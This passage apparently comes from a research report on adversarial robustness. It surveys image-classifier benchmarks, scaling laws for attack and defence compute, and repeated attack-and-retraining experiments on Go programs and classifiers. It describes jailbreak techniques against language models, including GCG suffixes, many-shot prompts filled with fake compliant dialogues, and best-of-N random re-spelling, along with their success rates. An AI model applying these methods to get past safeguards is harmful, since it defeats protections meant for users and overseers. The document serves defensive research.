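| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| 2025 | A vision transformer with longer training | 75.0% | 95.8% |

In April 2026, the 2024 network was still first on RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which is not on the leaderboard, reports 74.97%, apparently the highest published figure for adversarial training. Attackers therefore still succeed on about a quarter of the pictures, down from 56% in 2018.

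MeanSparse, which modifies the internal signals of an already trained network, briefly seemed to do better. Applied to the 2024 network, it gave 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack later reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. Another leaderboard entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so a defence can do well against it by interfering with its search.

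Much of the progress came from training on additional ordinary pictures. The training program creates a new attack on each picture using the network's current weights, so none of these results comes from accumulating old attacks. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures. With only the real training set, it correctly classified 56.9% of pictures attacked with PGD. When nine in ten training pictures were synthetic, it correctly classified 73.8%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robust learning can need far more ordinary examples than standard learning does.

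The quality of the pictures matters as well as the number. Two RobustBench entries use the same type of network. The one from a 2021 paper trained on 100 million synthetic pictures and reached 66.10% accuracy under attack. The one from a 2023 paper trained on 50 million pictures from a better generator and reached 70.69%. The training methods may have differed in other ways, but having twice as many pictures did not make up for the weaker generator.

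These gains have come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is the image equivalent of over-refusal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the 98 networks trained for the usual threat model were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points. The best networks lose less, but even the ten most robust on CIFAR-10 were on average almost six points behind the best ordinary classifier.

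CIFAR-100 is also much harder to defend than CIFAR-10. The best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 42.66% of attacked CIFAR-100 images, and Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%. Both figures are close to the accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2018.

### The predicted ceiling

How far could more data and larger networks take this? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. They used seven sets of pictures of different quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For pictures of perfect quality, the main formula is

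*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the data grow. The last term, *E*, is the loss that remains however large they become, and it is higher when the training pictures are worse.

The formulas indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more pictures and gained about one percentage point. They then used more computation and 300 million synthetic pictures to train the 73.71% network.

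But the same formulas predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off near 90%. The predicted loss falls to 0.53 at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times what the record network needed, and more computation can lower it only to about 0.48, even with perfect pictures. Matching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

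The 10³⁰ figure is a rough estimate. It extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, and the fit includes only one family of networks, WideResNets. Wu and colleagues later got a slightly better result with a different design, so the constants may differ between architectures. The prediction of sharply diminishing returns is more secure, because three formulas with different assumptions gave similar answers. Better training methods could still change the outcome, and Bartoldson and colleagues think progress depends on finding them.

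### Pictures that no longer match their labels

Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. The benchmark keeps a picture's original label after any change within the limit, so an attacked horse still counts as a horse. On pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8 in every color value can sometimes remove the visible signs of a horse or add those of another animal. A network that then classifies the picture as a deer is marked wrong, even if most people would also call it a deer.

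Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often an attack leaves a picture that no longer clearly shows its original class. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify those pictures, and the people also rated their confidence. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the other invalid pictures didn't clearly show anything.

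Attacked pictures that also fool people may be more common when the network is robust. Research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks prepared on a robust network fool people more easily. A likely reason is that a robust network ignores faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so the attacker has to change something people would also respond to.

| | All test pictures | Without invalid pictures |
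|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated average) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures raises both scores by about six points and leaves the difference almost unchanged. The network still failed on 1,902 recognizable pictures. Changed labels can therefore explain why nobody should expect 100% on this test, but not why the network does worse than people.

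The estimate of about 90% accuracy for people is rough. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the estimate assumes that they would have been right on every attacked picture that the network got right. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people. Still, the estimate is close to the ceiling that the scaling formulas predicted from the networks alone.

### Other kinds of change

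All these results hold for one kind of change, in which no single color value may move more than a set amount, called an L∞ limit. Xiong and colleagues list the common alternatives: L₀ counts how many values change, L₁ adds up the sizes of the changes, and L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures.

These limits allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ limit allows an attacker to shift every value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The usual L₂ limit is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it on one value, moving it by half the full range, which is 16 times what the L∞ limit allows. If the attacker spread it evenly over the picture, each value could shift by only about 2.3/255. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so training against one leaves part of the other uncovered.

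Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other distance measures. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists the failure to transfer across threat models as one of the main weaknesses of adversarial training. In early work, though, Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained only on L∞ attacks, also resisted quite large L₂ changes. They measured this with PGD, which can overstate robustness if the search gets stuck. The same network's accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the L∞ limit slightly above the value used in training.

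*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with official scores from 43.21% to 70.69%, under L∞, L₂ and L₁ limits on image changes. The paper concludes that testing several kinds of change exposes worst-case failures that testing only one kind misses. Some tests used L∞ limits of up to 0.3, almost ten times the limit used in the networks' training. Failures at that size are expected, and the smaller L₁ and L₂ changes are the more relevant test.

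Some changes don't fit any of these distances well. Shifting the hue and saturation of a cat picture without changing its brightness can change many color values by a lot, yet a person still sees a cat. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which such shifts cut the accuracy of image networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. The study itself tested 36 vision models on six categories of attack. Adversarial fine-tuning improved resistance to changes in a picture's structure but not to changes in its colors.

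That is roughly what Dai and colleagues' theorem would suggest if color shifts work through features that the training did not stabilize. Mądry and colleagues describe training against several attackers as a more thorough approximation of the worst case. A developer could add color shifts to the training attacks, but would first have to think of them.

### What language lacks

The limit of 8 out of 255 is somewhat arbitrary, and it allows some changes that alter a picture's true class. It has still been very useful because researchers agreed on it, so they can compare a result from 2018 with one from 2025. It also makes the projection step in PGD trivial, since a program only has to check whether each color value exceeds the limit and, if so, move it back within range.

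Prompts have no agreed limit of this kind. No measure of distance can show whether a reworded request is still harmful, so someone has to judge its meaning. Mądry and colleagues gained some confidence that they were close to the worst case by starting their search from 100,000 random points. Prompts allow no equivalent check, because it only makes sense once the boundaries of the search are fixed.

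Developers of language models therefore have to define the attacks they care about largely by example, using a collected set of attacks or whatever an automated attacker finds. Using a tactic outside those examples is much like changing the hue of a picture when the network has trained only on small shifts in each color value.

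## How attack and defence scale with compute in language models

Without an agreed limit on what an attacker may write, nobody can measure how close a language model is to resisting every attack. Researchers can still measure how much computation (compute) an attack takes. They fix the method of attack, vary how much compute the attacker and the defender use, and compare how much each side gains.

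### Two hundred new attacks per round

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examines how attack and defence scale with compute in two families of open models. Pythia is an older family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text, which makes it easy to compare sizes. Qwen2.5 is newer, and the experiments used versions with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

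The team turned most of the models into classifiers that choose between two answers. The six tasks were to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations is more helpful, which of two conversations is more harmless, whether passwords match, and which of two words is longer. The attack success rate here is the share of test examples that a model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

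The main attack, GCG, used gradients to search for a separate ten-token suffix for each input. Before adversarial training, larger models were often harder to attack, but not consistently. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

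Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds:

1. Run GCG on a sample of training examples against the current model, and add 200 newly attacked examples to a pool that holds all the earlier ones.
2. Draw 1,000 examples for training. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and those that the model gets most wrong. The rest are ordinary examples.
3. Train the model on them, save a copy, and start the next round with a longer search.

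This is a small, fast version of the collection cycle, with a growing corpus and new attacks on each updated model. After five rounds, with only 1,000 attacks collected, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held against attacks that used twice as many search steps as the longest in training.

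The test attacks were new and optimized against the retrained model. For a single, well-defined kind of attack, then, collecting more examples greatly reduces the success rate of new attacks.

Larger models also needed fewer rounds. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used a similar procedure and measured how many training examples it takes to reduce GCG's success rate to 10%. The number was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.42, so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many examples. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed more compute in total to become equally robust.

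Most of that compute goes into finding the attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) used the same procedure on models of about 1 to 8 billion weights, and the training itself took less than 3% of the total compute. Finding useful attacks with less compute could therefore help defenders a great deal. Howe and colleagues point to methods that attack the model's internal representations instead of searching for text.

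### What a doubling buys

For each saved copy of a model, the team estimated how much compute an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted this against the compute already spent on adversarial training, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points lie roughly on straight lines, which corresponds to

attacker's compute = *c* × (defender's compute)^*s*

where *s* is the slope of the line and *c* is a constant. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker has to multiply its own by 2^*s* to keep succeeding 2% of the time.

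The slope was below 1 for every model size. As an illustration, a slope of 0.5 would mean that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much as before to keep its success rate at 2%. If the attacker also doubles its compute, its success rate rises above 2%. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender has to quadruple its own, and to raise it tenfold, the defender has to use a hundred times as much.

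The returns diminish, but they did not reach a ceiling in the range the experiments covered. Any slope above zero means that more training keeps increasing the compute an attack needs, whereas the scaling formulas for CIFAR-10 predict that accuracy under attack will level off.

The slope also compares rates of growth, not total compute. A developer trains the model once, while an attacker using GCG has to run the attack again for each input. In one Pythia experiment, the defensive training used 0.001% of the compute used in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. An attack that used a tenth as much compute as the defensive training on a single input succeeded about half the time before that training and less than 10% of the time after it.

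Attackers had the advantage at every model size in the study, but the trend across sizes favours defenders. With larger models, a given amount of defence compute, relative to pretraining compute, forced the attacker to use more compute. If this trend continues beyond the sizes studied, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation.

### When the attack differs from the training

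Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on attacks not used in training. One of these, BEAST, builds a suffix token by token without gradients and is weaker than GCG. RandomToken tries random suffixes until one works.

| Trained against | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG text at the end | BEAST text at the end | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| GCG text at the end | GCG text 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
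| GCG text at the end | GCG text at the start | No size was reliably protected |
| Random text at the end | GCG text at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and less on large ones |

Although training on a strong attack protected against a weaker one, training on a weak attack did little against a stronger one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found the same in its own experiments, where GCG's success rate stayed above 10% against models of every size after training on random suffixes. Even a large corpus of weak attacks may therefore add little protection against stronger ones.

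The failure against text at the start of the input is more worrying, because the attacker used the same search to find the same kind of meaningless string and only put it somewhere else. This test takes much more compute, so the team ran it only once per model, and the exact rates are uncertain. A developer could fix this particular gap by also training on attacks placed at the start. But the experiment shows that protection can be this narrow even when new attacks of the trained kind succeed less than 5% of the time.

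### Many-shot jailbreaking

GCG produces strings that nobody would write, but *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack made of ordinary text. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, then adds the real request. Language models learn from examples in their prompts, so with enough of these demonstrations the model continues the pattern and complies. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, the attack never worked with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256.

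The team measured success by the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer. On average, the negative logarithm of this probability followed

*C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations. A lower value means that the attack is closer to working. *C* sets the starting point of the curve, the exponent *α* sets how fast each further demonstration helps the attacker, and *K* is the level that the curve approaches in the end. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log graph, with a slope of −*α*.

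Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers to attack prompts containing up to ten demonstrations, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the harmless answers, and reinforcement learning both raised the starting point but left the exponent almost unchanged. The trained models were less likely to give a harmful answer to a short prompt, but they still learned bad behavior from a long one about as quickly as before.

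Lowering *α* can increase the number of demonstrations an attacker needs far more than raising *C* does. For example, if *K* is zero, *α* is 0.25, and an attack needs 100 demonstrations, then training that raises *C* by 20% increases the number needed by a factor of 1.2⁴, to about 207. Training that halves *α* instead increases it to 10,000. If training brings *α* to zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

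A higher starting point may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. But the longest prompts that models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, which gives attackers room for far more than twice as many demonstrations. Attackers can also combine the demonstrations with a second kind of jailbreak, which lowers the starting point again.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that the model should resist. The fine-tuning flattened the slope considerably and removed it on some test sets. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated inappropriate at the longest prompts tested.

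| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21% | 4% |
| Prompts meant to produce insults | 96% | 0% |

The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it could still learn a harmless task from examples in its prompt.

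Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference comes from the variety of their training attacks. Half of these replaced the markers that separate the speakers with invented ones, and without such examples the model did not generalize beyond its training set. Prompt length may also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on three times as many, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the type of prompt, and tested on no more than 48. Their model could not process much longer prompts, so they could not test whether the slope stays flat. On the first set of harmful requests some slope remained, and they projected that the attack would start to work again at around 256 demonstrations.

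Both results can be right. Varied examples may stop a model from learning bad behavior at the lengths covered in training, but there is no guarantee that they will at longer lengths.

Model size had the opposite effect from the one Howe and colleagues found. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the demonstrations, so the attack needed fewer of them to succeed. The attack exploits an ability that developers want to improve, and a trend that holds for meaningless suffixes may reverse for attacks like this one.

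### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to a model up to 10,000 times, randomly changing the spelling and capitalization each time. They counted a request as successful if at least one attempt worked. People checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged.

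With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once without any changes succeeded on 0.6% of the requests, 100 attempts per request succeeded on 41%, and 10,000 attempts succeeded on 78%. With GPT-4o, 10,000 attempts succeeded on 89% of the requests, while 100 attempts per request succeeded on half of them and cost only $9.

The share of broken requests, *R*, roughly followed

−log *R* = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

where *N* is the number of attempts per request and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The two Claude figures correspond to a *b* of about 0.28. The same curve gives 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks fewer additional requests than the one before. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result at the full number, and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, images and sound.

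A successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. A prompt enters an attack corpus because it worked once, but for this kind of attack that is mostly luck. If a developer stored 1,000 such prompts and replayed each of them once against the same model, with no retraining, only about 200 would work. The success rate of the corpus would seem to have dropped from 100% to 20%, so a fair comparison between the old model and a retrained one has to replay the prompts on both.

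It is also unclear what a model could learn from such a prompt, since the particular scrambling hardly matters. Retraining would have to make the model less likely to give a harmful answer to the underlying request, however it is spelled. If retraining made each attempt at each request ten times less likely to work, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to get harmful answers to the same share of requests. This would raise the cost from $9 to about $90, a real improvement but one that would deter few attackers.

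### Is the curve a power law?

If all requests were equally hard to break, the share of unbroken requests would shrink exponentially with repeated attempts. Real curves flatten because requests vary in difficulty, as the Opus 4.6 scenarios do. The easy ones break early, so further attempts go mostly to hard ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a formula in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assumed that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed is then proportional to *N*^(−*α*), a power law. The exponent *α* (unrelated to the one for many-shot prompts) depends on how many requests have a chance very close to zero. Using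 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes used by Hughes and colleagues did worse than a trained attacking model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who tests with one attempt per request could therefore start by patching an attack that is less effective over repeated attempts.

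Two other groups disagree that the curve is always a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong enough attack string makes the share of unbroken requests fall exponentially:

unbroken share ≈ *C* · *k*^(−*ν*) · *e*^(−*μk*)

Here *k* is the number of samples drawn from the model, and the other letters are constants. If *μ* is zero, this is a power law. If *μ* is positive, even the safest request has some minimum chance of breaking on every try, so all requests break fairly soon. Under attack, a small Llama model with 3 billion weights showed this faster decline, while a stronger model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed close to a power law.

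Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponential part of the curve comes from using too few test requests. With 400 requests, the end of the curve depends on the single hardest one, and the chance that any one request survives always shrinks exponentially. When the test included more requests, the exponential decline started later.

Biroli also found that the exponent was not fixed before that point. For one open model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of the unbroken requests still unbroken if the exponent is 0.1, but only 1% if it is 2. A forecast that fixes the exponent from a small number of attempts would therefore make a model look safer than it is. Biroli's formula, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicted the unbroken share up to 10,000 attempts to within about 23% on two Qwen models. Feng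 and colleagues' formula was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other.

Hughes and colleagues had seen hints of the same thing. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates, and the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly in the attacker's favor.

The new evidence is limited. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, which ordinary users can't do. On one model, people considered only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge to be harmful. But the drift in the exponent also appeared with a stricter judge, which people agreed with 79% of the time.

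In all of these accounts, the attack success rate keeps rising with the number of attempts. They differ on how quickly attacks succeed on the last and hardest requests.

### The cost of a breach

Counting attempts ignores how much compute each one uses, although a GCG step can use over a hundred times as much as sending one prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. Its main measure is the average compute per request at which an attack has succeeded on half of the requests in a test set. The paper compares GCG, PAIR's rewritten requests and a set of fixed templates, with each attack given up to ten steps per request.

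| Trillions of operations to break half the HarmBench requests | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
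| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG needed about 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, while the templates needed less than three times as much. Much of GCG's increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many weights. On the larger model, GCG used over 17 times as much compute as the templates, so an attacker with a choice would not use it. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also found attacks based on rewriting prompts more efficient than ones based on optimization. Increasing the compute GCG needs, as Howe and colleagues did, may therefore not increase the compute needed for the most efficient attack.

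Further training made models harder to attack in some cases and easier in others. Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training, was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages removed part of that protection. After extra safety training of Qwen3-4B, PAIR needed about 40% more compute and the templates needed slightly more, but the share of requests that GCG broke within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%.

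The compute needed for an attack also differed by up to a factor of five between categories of harm on the same model, so the averages hide weak spots. None of these amounts is large, since a modern data-center GPU at full speed can do 22.8 trillion operations in well under a second. The measure leaves out the time people spend inventing an attack, which may be a greater burden than the compute until someone publishes the attack.

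### Classifiers, small models and frontier systems

Classifiers make these experiments possible because a program can check whether an attack worked. The results apply most directly to input filters, which are also classifiers, and an attacker can get past a filter by reversing a single decision. Getting a chat model to write a complete and useful answer to a harmful request may be harder, and success is harder to check. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful questions and found the larger ones consistently harder to attack. Those models had already had ordinary safety training, but the team did not adversarially train them itself.

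A trend that holds from 8 million to 12 billion weights could well continue some way beyond that range, but the success rates measured in these small models are almost no help in predicting those for a much larger system with several layers of defence. The trends also depend on the attack, since larger models resisted suffix attacks better but were more vulnerable to many-shot attacks. Superhuman Go programs lose to simple attacks, so skill at a task does not by itself protect a system.

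GCG also needs the model's gradients, which companies don't release for their best models, so using it directly on those models may be impossible. Many-shot prompts, templates and repeated attempts don't need gradients. Anil and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues tested such attacks on leading models from 2023 and 2024, so their evidence is more relevant to frontier systems than the classifier results, though those models are now old.

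*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and their success rate dropped sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. A new frontier model may therefore do well in tests partly because every available attacker is weaker. As attackers' models improve after its release, it is likely to become easier to break unless the developer keeps retraining it.

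## Experiments that repeat the cycle of attack and retraining

If developers have to keep retraining a model after release, it matters whether each round leaves fewer successful attacks to find. A few teams have tested this over many rounds, and two of the longest experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, a newly trained attacker could still beat a superhuman Go program in most games after nine rounds. In the other, people found it increasingly hard over twenty rounds to fool a model that judges whether a sentence follows from a passage.

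### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. But in 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games.

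The attacking program uses a cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses all of it at once. An amateur would see the danger and save the ring by capturing the small group inside. The program is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

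*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could remove this weakness. Go should be a favorable case for the defender, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves and KataGo already plays much better than people. The paper assumes that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see the weights.

### Training on known positions

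In December 2022, KataGo's developer began defending against the attack by starting some of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. These games made up 0.08% of practice games at first and a few tenths of a percent later, as online players found more examples. The positions were in effect a harvested corpus, and the program trained on them never lost to the original attacker.

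Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker against the defended program. Its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%, and the fine-tuning took 8% as much compute as the defence. The fine-tuned attacker used a slight variant of its old strategy.

Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and the program plays better with more of them. The December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits. At 4,096 visits, successive versions did as follows against an attacker trained to beat them:

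| KataGo version | Time spent training on attack positions | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

The attackers had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was getting weaker. But there is no sign of a steady decline in new attackers' win rates either, even though each fix worked well against the attack it targeted. After the developer added positions from the December 2023 attacker to the training data, that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another attacker for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

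They also found a different kind of attack by starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. The attack leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developer added examples to the training data, the attack failed in all 200 test games.

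### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on stored positions prepares the defender only for attacks that already exist, so Tseng and colleagues also repeated the cycle of attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once the defender's win rate stopped improving, they fine-tuned the attacker against the new defender.

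The final defender lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. It still resisted the oldest attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round.

To test the final defender properly, the researchers trained a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. It started from the same early version that had led to the two-stone attack, and it won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits. At 256 visits, it won over 60% after only 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat KataGo with no defence. Nine rounds of retraining therefore did not slow a new attacker's progress at low search.

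The fresh attacker used less than 5% of the final defender's total compute, but this comparison overstates the attacker's advantage because most of the defender's compute, 21,681 of 28,296 GPU-days, went into KataGo's ordinary training in Go. The nine rounds took about 4,400 GPU-days, and the fresh attacker took 1,401, roughly a third as much.

The defender did much better with more search. At 4,096 visits the fresh attacker won 4% of games, and further training had stopped helping it. A second new attacker, which started from the original cyclic attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Before the nine rounds, the original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 72% at ten million, so retraining did help the defender when it could search more.

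It did not help against every attacker. After the last round of defence, the team trained the main series' attacker once more, and no defender trained against this ninth version. It won 59% of games against a defender using 4,096 visits and 42% against one using 65,536, although it had trained only against defenders using up to 512.

That series also shows how easily a weak search can be mistaken for a lack of remaining attacks. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat. Someone who stopped after round 8 might have concluded that the attacks were running out. But the ninth attacker, which had over three times as much training as the eighth, beat the defender from every round.

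All nine attackers used rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can defend against one version can defend against practically all of them, but KataGo could not. Nine rounds of patches failed to close this one family of attacks, whereas in the worked example with 1,000 attack types, one patch could close a whole family of ten.

The retraining also made the program slightly worse at ordinary Go, and the undefended KataGo won 66% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that used a transformer, the design behind language models, and an attacker fine-tuned against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

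### Twenty rounds with crowd workers

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used human attackers and ran more than twice as many rounds. The model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement is definitely true given that paragraph. One paragraph mentions that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children, and in the last round a worker fooled the model with the true statement that Michael had at least nine uncles and aunts.

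The team used only ten paragraphs so that a small amount of data could cover them thoroughly. In each round, paid workers wrote 550 statements. Each worker got one paragraph, wrote ten statements about it, and saw the model's answer after each one. Workers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model if other people agreed on the right answer. The team then retrained the model on everything collected so far and put the new version online for the next round, about a day later.

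Two other groups of workers did the same job under different conditions. One wrote statements without seeing any model, which is how researchers usually collect such data. The other tried to fool a model that never changed.

Workers fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, while their success rate against the unchanged model stayed roughly constant. If the decline had come from workers growing bored or careless over the twenty rounds, their success against the unchanged model should have fallen too. So retraining made new attacks by these workers less likely to succeed.

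The team also trained a separate model on each of the three sets of data and tested it on 979 statements that researchers wrote without trying to fool any model. After twenty rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. But during the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements did best. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suggest that varied and difficult examples are hard to learn from when there are few of them, and help only when the set is large. Each statement written to fool a model also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because it took longer to write and check.

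Two other results suggest that the model still had weaknesses. The best version got 84.4% of the test statements right, compared with 93.2% for people. The team stopped after twenty rounds because accuracy on its validation data was levelling off, and by then the model had seen about 700 examples for each paragraph. The improvement was also limited to those paragraphs, since the retrained models did about as well as the original model on two standard test sets with other texts.

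### Time needed to find a failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long it takes people to find a new successful attack. The team, mostly at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, trained a classifier to block one-sentence story continuations in which a character gets hurt. An attack succeeded when a continuation that described an injury got past the classifier.

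They attacked and retrained the classifier in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand that fooled the classifier.
2. A language model paraphrased those stories, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still missed.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

The three rounds added almost 19,000 examples to the training data, about two thirds of them paraphrases. Contractors then attacked the original and retrained classifiers without knowing which one they had.

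| Average time to find a failure | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

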